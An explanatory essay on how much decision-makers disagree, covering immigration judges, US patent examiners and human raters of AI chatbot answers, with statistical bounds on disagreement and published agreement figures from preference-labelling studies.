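An invented example shows why this helps. Two first-round judges each let 20% of appeals through, so judging by their rates alone, they might agree on every appeal. But half of the appeals that judge A lets through later succeed, compared with 30% of judge B's. As a share of all appeals, A lets through 10% that would succeed and 10% that would fail, while B lets through 6% and 14%. The judges differ by four points in each group, so if appeals were assigned at random, they must disagree on at least 8% of them.

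Norris estimated that Canadian judges with the same approval rate disagreed about 13% of claimants. A later version of the work makes fewer assumptions and also covers judges with different approval rates. It estimates that judges disagree on at least 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. That is high because the court approves only 14% of claims on average, so two typical judges who never approved the same claimant would disagree on just 28%.

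Votes on the same panel are a less reliable guide to what judges would do alone, because panel members influence each other. In São Paulo, one judge writes a preliminary opinion and votes first. From the rates of these first votes, Sigstad calculated that pairs of judges should disagree on at least 7% of cases, but they disagreed on 0.6% when they sat together. A colleague who was ten points stricter made a judge 3.5 points more likely to vote for the prosecution, so the low rate of disagreement was probably due partly to judges going along with their colleagues.

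Researchers can also compare similar cases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates decided whether defendants could go home without paying cash bail. Rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

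Similar cases can still differ. When Manchanda and colleagues read the files behind a sample of rulings that their models couldn't predict, every one involved a mistake in the records, a charge from outside the county, or something the magistrate had mentioned but the data left out. Hidden differences like these should lower both figures, so the 21-point difference between them is better evidence of disagreement than the 55% alone, unless each magistrate's own cases were also more alike in ways the data didn't record.

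### Is asylum a lottery?

The Miami figures are for claims by Colombians and come from *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag. The study analysed almost 80,000 asylum cases that immigration judges decided between 2000 and 2004. In Los Angeles, 23 judges' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 9% to 81%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues concluded that in many cases nothing mattered more than which judge the clerk assigned.

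The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found wide ranges. Between May 2007 and September 2014, judges granted between 23% and 83% of "affirmative" asylum applications in New York and between 0 and 31% in Los Angeles. People make affirmative applications before the government starts to deport them. The GAO also estimated that a representative applicant's chances could differ by 47 percentage points between two judges with the same recorded background. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* put a typical applicant's chances at between 15% and 71%, depending on the judge.

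Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, object that these studies read gaps between rates as disagreement about cases. The widest gap in a court also compares its two most extreme judges, whereas most applicants' alternatives lie somewhere in between. And some of the judges being compared could never have drawn the same case. Auerbach and Sobel therefore reanalysed the period that the GAO had covered, with several changes to the design:

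- They kept only affirmative applications. People already facing deportation may decide whether to apply for asylum after learning who their judge is.
- They chose cases by the date of filing. Choosing by the date of decision, as the earlier studies did, mixes slow old cases with quick new ones.
- They credited the outcome to the first judge assigned, since a different judge held the last hearing in 29% of cases.
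- They compared that judge only with colleagues who had hearings in the same court on the same day, and they made no comparisons between courts.
- They counted abandoned, withdrawn and otherwise closed cases as "not granted". The GAO had done the same, but *Refugee Roulette* left those cases out.
- They kept cases that went to appeal, which the GAO had left out.
- They did not adjust for whether the applicant had a lawyer, because some applicants hire one only after they know the judge.

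This left 92,218 cases in the 16 busiest courts. For each case, a statistical model estimated how likely the assigned judge and one eligible colleague each were to grant asylum, using the applicant's nationality and language, the dates of the case, and facts about the judges. Applying Fischman's kind of bound to these estimates put average agreement between 62.7% and 88.4%.

To narrow this range, Auerbach and Sobel make assumptions about facts missing from the records, especially the strength of each applicant's evidence. They first assume that these facts influence all judges in the same direction, so a document that makes one judge more likely to grant asylum doesn't make another less likely. This raises the minimum to about 73%. How far the true figure exceeds that minimum depends on how much the unrecorded facts matter. Auerbach and Sobel prefer to assume that these facts align the judges'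 decisions as strongly as the recorded ones do, which gives 78.2%.

| What the judges have in common | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| As little as the rates allow | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| Only their response to the recorded facts | 73% | 27% |
| Unrecorded facts matter as much as recorded ones | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| Unrecorded facts matter three times as much | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| As much as the rates allow | 88.4% | 11.6% |

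Auerbach and Sobel consider 78.2% substantial agreement and call the earlier blanket condemnation largely unsubstantiated. A court of eight judges would have roughly that rate of agreement if they split seven to one in every case. But the same rate means that an eligible colleague would have reached the other result in about one case in five, or some 20,000 of the cases in the study. An applicant could reasonably call this a lottery, even though most cases would end the same way whoever decided them.

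If judges ignored the files and granted asylum at random, at their court's average rate, they would still agree 67.5% of the time. The preferred estimate is about a third of the way from 67.5% to 100%. Auerbach and Sobel reject this comparison with chance, because two judges who consider the same facts have no reason to decide independently. That is a good objection to treating chance as a model of how judges behave, but judges could still reach 67.5% agreement without reading the files.

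The definition of agreement also affects the result. Judges granted 29.6% of the applications and denied 10.3%. The rest ended in other ways, such as when the applicant withdrew or a court closed the file without a ruling. Auerbach and Sobel had good reason to keep these cases, as Fischman's finding about abandoned claims shows. But their measure counts a denial by one judge and an administrative closure by another as the same answer, even though a denial may lead to deportation when a closure would not.

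The overall figure also combines courts that differed widely. New York handled about a third of all the applications and granted 55.8% of them. An assigned judge's chance of granting a case there differed from a colleague's by 21 percentage points on average, so disagreement was at least 21%. If the judges had only the recorded facts in common as influences on their decisions, it was around 40%. Auerbach and Sobel attribute the largest gaps to six outliers among New York's twenty busiest judges, though six of twenty is a large share to call outliers. In West Los Angeles, which granted only 8.8% of applications, the average gap was under six points, and agreement was above 70% on any assumption.

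### When nearly every answer is no

Judges tended to agree most in the courts that granted asylum least often. Low grant rates partly explain this, since two judges who each grant 2% of claims can disagree on at most 4% of them. Grant rates have since fallen across the whole system. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted 5.5% of the claims they decided in June 2026 and denied 94.1%. (The other 0.4% received a different kind of protection.) At one point during Joe Biden's presidency, they had granted more than half.

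At a grant rate of 5.5%, average disagreement cannot exceed about 11%, so average agreement must be at least 89%, even if no two judges would ever grant the same claim. When judges granted half of the claims, average disagreement in a large court could have reached 50%.

In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38% of those in post at the end of fiscal 2024. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 were serving before Donald Trump returned to office. Most longer-serving judges also became stricter. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share of cases at the end than at the beginning, and the median increase was 28 percentage points.

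Fischman's lower bound also applies to one judge at two times. If the claims were comparable in both years, a judge whose denial rate rose by 28 points would have decided at least 28% of them differently five years earlier. In that case, judges could agree more with their present colleagues while agreeing less with their own past decisions. But TRAC points out that the mix of cases and government policy also affect denial rates, so the claims may not have been comparable. Either way, the higher agreement is not evidence that judges apply the law correctly now or did so before.

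Comparisons of judges over several years need similar care. *TRAC's Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half (2025)* reports that over six years one San Francisco judge granted 97.1% of asylum claims and another 4.8%. If both judges had drawn from the same pool of claims, they would have disagreed on at least 92% of them. But a judge who heard most of their claims in 2021 and one who heard most of theirs in 2025 would have drawn from different pools, so part of the gap could come from changes over time.

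### One rater for each answer

Suppose two raters check a chatbot's answers for harmful content, and each answer goes to only one of them. Rater A flags 20% of answers and Rater B flags 35%. If the two sets of answers are comparable, the raters would disagree on between 15% and 55% of answers. (Fischman's working paper uses the same two rates for a pair of judges. It prints the upper figure as 45%, but its own formula gives 55%.) A manager who reported the 15-point gap as the disagreement rate would be assuming that B would flag every answer that A flags.

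Even the 15% depends on random assignment. If raters pick their own work from a queue, or if A works at night when most of the prompts are about programming, B may have seen more harmful answers. Software can easily prevent this by assigning each answer at random to one of the raters qualified to judge it. The project should also keep a record of skipped answers, because a rater who skips the difficult ones changes which cases get decided, just as asylum seekers do when they give up after being assigned a strict judge.

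Once assignment is random, the project can narrow the range without collecting more labels. Fischman suggests dividing the cases into types, calculating the bounds for each type, and averaging them. In this invented example, half of the answers give medical advice and half describe violence.

| | A flags | B flags | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 35% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
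| Violence | 5% | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| All answers, from the overall rates | 20% | 35% | 15% | 55% |
| All answers, averaging the two types | 20% | 35% | 40% | 55% |

A is stricter about medicine and B is stricter about violence, but these differences partly cancel out in the overall rates. Dividing the answers by type raises the least possible disagreement from 15% to 40%. It would not rise if B were stricter by a similar amount on both types.

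A small set of shared answers shows the overlap, which the rates can't, but the project has to choose that set at random. Asking for a second label only when an answer looks doubtful or somebody complains can produce a misleading sample, as immigration appeals did. *Parker (2015), in Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, research shows*, reports a study by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Judges who ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues were no more likely to be reversed on appeal. Strict judges also tended to rule quickly, which left immigrants less time to find a lawyer and appeal, so the appeal board saw a small and skewed sample of the cases. The raters should also work without seeing each other's labels, or they may start to defer to each other as the judges in São Paulo did.

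Suppose that A and B both label 200 randomly chosen answers, and that their overall rates are again 20% and 35%. Both flag 30 of the answers, A alone flags 10, B alone flags 40, and neither flags the other 120. They disagree on 50 answers, or 25%. Allowing for sampling error, the disagreement rate for the whole project is probably between 19% and 31%. Based on the overall rates alone, it could have been anywhere from 15% to 55%. B is stricter overall but passed ten answers that A flagged, so a difference in severity can't fully explain the disagreement. The manager can read those ten answers and ask both raters for their reasons.

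## How much do patent examiners differ, and why?

Raters who explain a disagreement may leave out the conditions they worked under, such as how much time they had or who trained them. The US Patent and Trademark Office has released personnel records for thousands of examiners, so researchers can study these conditions there by comparing the records with the outcomes of more than a million applications.

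A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, called prior art, to decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. A claim isn't new if a single earlier document covers it. It is obvious if a skilled person would have arrived at it by combining or adapting earlier work. Obviousness takes longer to show, because the examiner must find the relevant earlier work and explain why someone would have combined or adapted it. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Examiners reject most applications at first, and applicants then narrow their claims or argue back. Examiners spend about 19 hours in total on each application, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners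 to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014).

### How far grant rates vary

In 2003, Iain Cockburn, Samuel Kortum and Scott Stern found that issued patents differed significantly depending on who had examined them, and that courts were more likely to uphold some examiners' patents than others'. They concluded that there may be as many patent offices as there are examiners. Because they studied issued patents, their results don't show how often each examiner rejects applications.

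Lemley and Sampat, in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, therefore started with applications. They followed 9,846 applications filed in January 2001, and the office granted 72% of them. The 2,797 examiners had only three or four of these applications each, too few to calculate individual grant rates, so Lemley and Sampat grouped the examiners by experience. Within the same technology group, examiners with at least eight years at the office had a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than those in their first two years. The more experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents from their own searches and were more likely to grant an application without a single rejection. This higher rate of immediate grants counts against the idea that veterans grant more because they are better at negotiating narrower claims, since an application granted at once involves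 no negotiation.

Some of the applications had also gone to the European Patent Office. Where the European office granted a patent, the American examiner's experience made no significant difference to the American decision. Where it refused one, the newest American examiners granted about 54%, and those with eight or more years of experience granted about 12 percentage points more. Lemley and Sampat don't treat the European decision as the correct one, but the pattern suggests that new and experienced examiners differ mainly over weaker applications.

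Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function*, calculated grant rates for more than 9,000 individual examiners. The average was 67%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If every application had a 67% chance of being granted, an examiner with 150 applications would usually have a grant rate within four points of the average. Some of the spread arises because applications succeed more often in certain fields of technology. After Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for technology, year, pay grade, experience and type of applicant, the spread was somewhat narrower but still far wider than chance would produce.

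### Less time, more patents

Lemley and Sampat could not say why veterans granted patents more often. Perhaps the stricter examiners had left, although those who quit within five years had granted about as often as their colleagues. Veterans might have fallen behind in their field, or become lax once nobody had to approve their work. Or they might have had less time, because the office expects examiners to work faster each time it promotes them.

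Frakes and Wasserman tested the last explanation in a 2014 study of about 1.4 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different pay grades, so lasting differences between examiners could not produce the result. A promotion usually cuts the time allowed for an application by 10% to 15%. The table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in grant rates across all fields.

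| Pay grade | Hours allowed (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in points | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

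Across their analyses, Frakes and Wasserman estimate the total rise in grant rates at 9 to 19 percentage points. Experience alone doesn't explain the rise, because grant rates jumped when examiners moved up a grade, then tended to fall the longer they stayed there. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was about seven points lower than on arrival. So the veterans in Lemley and Sampat's study may have granted more because they had been promoted, rather than because of what they had learned.

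Grant rates started to rise before the last two promotions, which let examiners sign decisions without a supervisor, so that change in supervision can't explain the earlier rise. Supervisors may also informally relax their review at lower grades, but to produce this pattern they would have to relax it at each promotion and then slowly tighten it again. The types of rejection also suggest that time is the cause. Obviousness, the ground that takes longest to argue, made up 45% of examiners' rejections on average, but its share was 4.4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners at higher grades also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed on the patents they granted.

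It is harder to tell whether the extra patents were mistakes. Owners must pay to keep a patent in force. They were more than 20 percentage points less likely to renew GS-14 examiners' patents after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. Frakes and Wasserman take this as a sign that the extra patents were weaker, but the eight-year drop is too large to come from those patents alone. On their estimates, an examiner who granted 54% of applications at GS-7 would grant 73% at GS-14, so the extra patents would be about a quarter of those the examiner granted at GS-14. Even if owners dropped every one of them, the renewal rate would fall by only about 26 points. A valid patent may also lapse because nobody wants the product.

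Examiners' incentives may add to the time pressure. The office gives them credit for making a first decision on an application and for finishing it, but no extra credit for a longer search. Critics say this favours granting, because a grant finishes the examiner's work while a rejected applicant can keep pursuing the application. But the credit system doesn't change when examiners are promoted, so it can't by itself explain why their grant rates jump then.

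### Does early training leave a lasting style?

Examiners who joined in 1993 granted 84% of the applications they decided between 2002 and 2012, while those who joined in 2010 granted 45%. Much of that gap arose because the 2010 recruits were junior throughout and worked only in the last few years of the period. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, controlled for the year of the decision, the technology, and the examiner's experience, pay grade and total time at the office. After these adjustments, examiners hired in 1993 still had a grant rate about 11 percentage points higher than those hired in the late 2000s.

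The timing fits what new examiners would have heard from their managers. In the 1990s the office described its primary mission as helping customers get patents, and it halved the staff who checked granted applications. In 2003 and 2004 it introduced many more checks, and the head of the examiners' union later said people had become afraid to grant patents. Examiners of all ages became stricter in these years, but the new recruits started out stricter and stayed that way. A new director, appointed in 2009, told staff that quality did not mean rejection, and recruits from 2011 and 2012 were again more generous.

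The office may also have hired different kinds of people at different times. Frakes and Wasserman's best evidence against this comes from 2006, when about half of the 1,218 new examiners attended an eight-month academy and the rest got the usual two weeks of training. The academy group's grant rate was later 2.3 percentage points lower. Both groups came from the same job market, but the office chose who attended the academy by technology rather than at random, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment for their fields.

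Frakes and Wasserman conclude that longer training instilled the strict culture of the time more deeply. But longer training might equally have lowered examiners' grant rates by making them better at finding faults. Only long training in a permissive period could separate the two explanations, because the culture would then raise grant rates while greater skill would still lower them.

The year examiners were hired accounts for roughly a fifth of the differences between them. Most of the differences are between examiners hired in the same year.

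### The same invention at five patent offices

None of these studies shows two examiners deciding the same application. The closest comparison comes from inventions whose owners seek patents in several countries. *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 408,133 such inventions from 2000 to 2006, each examined by at least two of the patent offices of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China. The offices reached different results on 31% of the inventions.

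Two offices can disagree because one has a lower standard, or because one has failed to follow its own. To separate these, de Rassenfosse and colleagues use a statistical model that gives each invention $i$ a level of merit $c_i$, which is the same everywhere, and each office $j$ a standard $\tau_j$. Leaving out some adjustments, the probability of a patent is

$$P(\text{office } j \text{ grants invention } i) = \Phi(c_i - \tau_j)$$

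where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An invention exactly at the office's standard has a 50% chance, one that is a unit above it has an 84% chance, and one that is a unit below it has a 16% chance. The model estimates merit and standards together, by finding values that fit the pattern of grants and refusals. With China's standard set at zero, the American standard is 0.90, the South Korean 1.21, the European 1.84 and the Japanese 2.40.

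An invention with a merit of 2 meets every standard except Japan's, so if Japan refuses it and the United States grants it, both have followed their own standards. Japan would breach its standard by granting the invention, which has a probability of about one in three in the model, and the United States would breach its standard by refusing it.

| Office | Its grants that another office refused | Because its own standard was lower | Because it breached its own standard | Because another office breached its standard |
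|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Europe | 21.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Japan | 13.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| South Korea | 25.7% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| China | 26.9% | 16.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% |

No office breached its own standard in more than 10% of its grants. Japan had the highest rate, largely because its standard is the highest and more of the inventions it examines fall below it. An office that breaches its own standard needs to get its examiners to agree on it, but an office whose standard is too low needs to raise it, because more careful examiners would only apply the low standard more faithfully.

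### Can it still be a lottery?

The American breach rate of 1.2% and the 20-point variation in grant rates between examiners measure different things, so a low breach rate doesn't mean that examiners agree. In this model, an office's standard is its average practice. Suppose an office would grant 67 of 100 applications by that standard. Half of its examiners are lenient and grant 77, the other half are strict and grant 57, and all rank the applications in the same order. Each lenient examiner then grants ten applications that fall short, and the strict ones grant none, so breaches make up 10 of every 134 grants, or 7.5%. Yet a lenient and a strict examiner would disagree on 20 of the 100 applications.

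Inventions that owners take abroad are also better than most. The US office granted 91% of them, compared with about two thirds of all applications, so this sample leaves out many of the borderline applications where the choice of examiner would matter most. Two examiners who each grant 91% of the same applications can disagree on at most 18% of them.

The US office refused about 28,000 applications in the sample, and according to the model, 59% of them met the office's own standard. These wrong refusals make up only 5% of all its decisions, because it refused so few applications. Some of these applicants may have given up for business reasons, since an American application usually fails when the applicant abandons it.

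The model's count also excludes any mistake that every office made. If all the examiners overlooked the same earlier publication, their agreement does not count as a breach. A competitor in court has much more reason to find that publication than an examiner does. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found courts had struck down about half of 299 disputed patents, although few patents reach trial and those that do tend to be doubtful.

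### Is the assignment really random?

Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors to find out how supervisors assign applications within a technology group. Most supervisors assigned them by the last digit of the serial number, and a minority gave the oldest application to whichever examiner was free. No interviewee described judging an application's strength before assigning it. Experienced and new examiners also received applications of similar length.

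However, Cesare Righi and Timothy Simcoe reported in 2017 that examiners within a group specialise, so some get more of one subtopic than others. Specialisation can be mistaken for leniency. Two examiners might both grant 80% of applications for hinges and 50% of those for locks. If hinges make up 90% of one examiner's work and locks make up 90% of the other's, their overall grant rates will be 77% and 53%, a 24-point gap, even though they are equally strict.

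Righi and Simcoe found no sign that supervisors sorted applications by importance, breadth or how well they deserved a patent, but nobody has a good measure of the last of these. The 20-point spread in raw grant rates is therefore weaker evidence of different standards than the jumps at promotion, when the examiner stays the same and usually keeps the same specialty. The jumps at the lower grades need some caution, because examiners received more applications from large companies as they rose from GS-7 to GS-12. The share from large companies was steady after that, but the grant rate still rose by about eight or nine points between GS-12 and GS-14.

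### Do appeals bring examiners closer together?

Applicants can appeal a rejection to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where three administrative judges review it. Until late 2012, the board could correct examiners who were too strict but did little about those who were too lenient, because nobody had a comparable way to challenge a grant there. Congress then gave competitors and other outsiders an effective way to do so.

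Frakes and Wasserman found that applications handled by strict examiners were more likely to end in a reversal by the board, and that patents granted by lenient examiners were more likely to be challenged. This is partly because an examiner who rejects more applications gives applicants more to appeal. The pattern could still bring examiners' grant rates closer together, unlike the immigration appeals, in which strict judges were no more likely to be reversed. Examiners whose rejections the board had reversed went on to grant more applications. They changed less when someone challenged a patent they had granted, perhaps because the challenge comes long after the examiner has finished with the file.

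Appeals therefore seem to make grant rates more alike, but mostly by making strict examiners more generous.

### What a labelling project can check

These studies contain no direct evidence about people who rate AI answers, so a labelling project shouldn't expect the same effect sizes. But it can check its own records for the same causes, most of which it controls.

A team that changes its time limit or its pay per answer can compare each rater's labels before and after, as Frakes and Wasserman did with examiners' promotions. The likely effect depends on what happens when a rater runs out of time. An examiner who finds no fault must grant the patent. A rater who checks answers for harmful content may likewise pass whatever looks fine at first glance, so tighter limits would let more bad answers through. When raters choose the better of two answers, neither is the default, and hurried raters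 might pick at random or judge by length. Payment per answer could have a similar effect, because it rewards finishing rather than checking.

If a project gives raters less time when it promotes them and also stops reviewing their work, it won't know which change affected their labels. It should review the answers raters passed as well as those they flagged. If it only looks into complaints about blocked answers, it will teach raters to block less. The patent board's reviews were similarly one-sided for years, because it could correct only refusals.

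The project can record when each rater started and which instructions they learned from, then give the same random set of answers to raters who trained at different times. If the early recruits are consistently more lenient, giving new instructions only to newcomers won't close the gap. Better still, the project can randomly assign new raters to short or long training, which the patent office did not do in 2006, and have both groups label the same answers.

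## How much do people disagree about AI answers, and why?

When several raters label the same answers, a project can count their disagreements instead of working out bounds from each rater's averages. The first large projects had several raters label only a sample of the answers. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings by about 40 contractors, and to save money it usually had only one of them label each comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that two contractors who labeled the same comparison agreed 72.6% of the time. In an earlier project, researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

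Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers on some 320 pairs of answers. Two raters for *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reached 72% agreement on 119 pairs, with a tie called by only one of them counted as half an agreement. Two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

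### Recent figures

Some newer projects use much more qualified raters, yet their agreement rates are similar. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to compare finished work from their own occupations, including spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports and chose one from each pair. *TaP* (2025) checked agreement on 300 pairs of ordinary answers.

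*SocialArena* (2026) tests social intelligence, and its raters chose from four labels. Raters for *AttuneBench* (2026) picked the better reply in emotional conversations. Raters for *MKA* (2026), by contrast, marked professional work against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value was within a set tolerance. In the table, kappa for three raters is Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's to more than two raters.

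| Task | Raters per item | Agreement between two raters | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare professional work | 3 | 71% | – | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Compare research reports | 3 | 71.4% | 0.43 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| Compare ordinary answers | 2 or more | nearly 80% | – | *TaP* |
| Compare answers, four labels | 3 | 57% (calculated from the splits) | – | *SocialArena* |
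| Compare emotional replies | 3 | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23, by pair of raters | *AttuneBench* |
| Check objective criteria | 3 | 99.8% | 0.996 | *MKA* |

The two rates of about 57% mean different things because random choices would match 25% of the time with four labels and 50% of the time with two. The raters of emotional replies, who had two labels, therefore agreed barely more often than chance. Among the research reports, agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts.

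It is hard to tell whether raters have improved since 2022, because models now write better answers, and two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. So careful raters today may agree no more often than hasty raters did when the pairs were easier.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher weighted kappa, 0.890, in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which covers more than 40,000 pairs of answers, each labelled by three to five raters. They calculated it after keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five people tossed coins to choose between A and B, at least three would always get the same result, so keeping the three closest labels would turn pure chance into perfect agreement. The filter had less effect on the real data, because the raters used a six-point scale and some pairs had only three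 labels to begin with. But 0.890 still measures agreement only among the labels that were kept, so it can't be compared with the unfiltered figures above.

### Unclear prompts and differences of taste

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a research survey, traces disagreement between raters to the material, the task or the rater, and notes that these interact. For example, a rater's background can matter more when the prompt is vague.

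Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in two sets of preference data. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and marked every cause that seemed to apply.

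| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

In one unclear prompt, a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. The user could have wanted either, and a follow-up question would have settled which. Disagreements about length are different because people prefer different lengths, so no follow-up question could settle the right length for everybody.

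Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal preferences explain most disagreements and mistakes explain only a minority. They based this on their own reading of the pairs, not on explanations from the raters. When three of the researchers sorted the same samples independently, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they disagreed quite often about the reasons.

### Skill and background

Of the entries in the table, errors come closest to a difference in skill, since one rater may catch a mistake that another misses. In 2022, Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with about five people rating each. One person's scores matched the average of the others only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32. (Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect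 agreement and 0 for chance.) When the researchers read cases where the crowd and an AI grader differed, they tended to agree with the AI grader, and suggested that the workers had too little knowledge or time.

Skill alone doesn't seem to bring agreement. The professionals in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues had relevant expertise and spent over an hour on a comparison, yet they still disagreed 29% of the time. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement, but a second group it hired without screening agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have labelled different material, but the result doesn't support the idea that screening had produced a consensus.

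Raters' backgrounds may also cause disagreement. The best-known evidence is DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Demographic factors predicted disagreement between its raters, as Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. PRISM, from 2024, gathered the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries about chatbot answers and found that they depended on the person and the context. Despite its range of countries, *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for lacking diversity of values and leaning heavily towards the West.

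In small studies, it is easy to read too much into raters' backgrounds. The two *AttuneBench* raters who agreed least, 49% of the time, were a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnosis. They were also the pair who differed most demographically, but with only three raters, any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural differences within Malaysia. For example, some Malaysians may date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Twenty Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the people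 who judged them.

Chua and colleagues attribute this to coexisting cultural outlooks. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority winners. Participants' written reasons are therefore better evidence of cultural differences than the 79% figure. The study does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable. A project that makes them choose only one may record a disagreement between two raters who would both have been content with either answer.

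Some developers want differences of opinion in their data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were told to rank answers by their own preferences, values and interests. Low agreement in such a dataset isn't a fault in the raters' work.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Raters can also disagree because they weigh an answer's merits differently, even when they agree on what it contains. The developer's instructions can settle some of these disagreements. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. A contractor who followed these instructions could therefore prefer one answer to a dangerous request when labelling and another when evaluating.

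Jafari and colleagues studied how experts rate AI answers when they share instructions but have their own ideas of good care. They wrote prompts in which imaginary users described suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and other problems, with varying severity and directness. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over eight rating scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on each scale, without knowing which model had written which answer.

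The main measure was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ measures how much raters differ in severity, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ combines personal patterns with occasion noise, much as in the survey of federal judges. An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common rule of thumb.

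| Scale | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of all three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
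| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All scales together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

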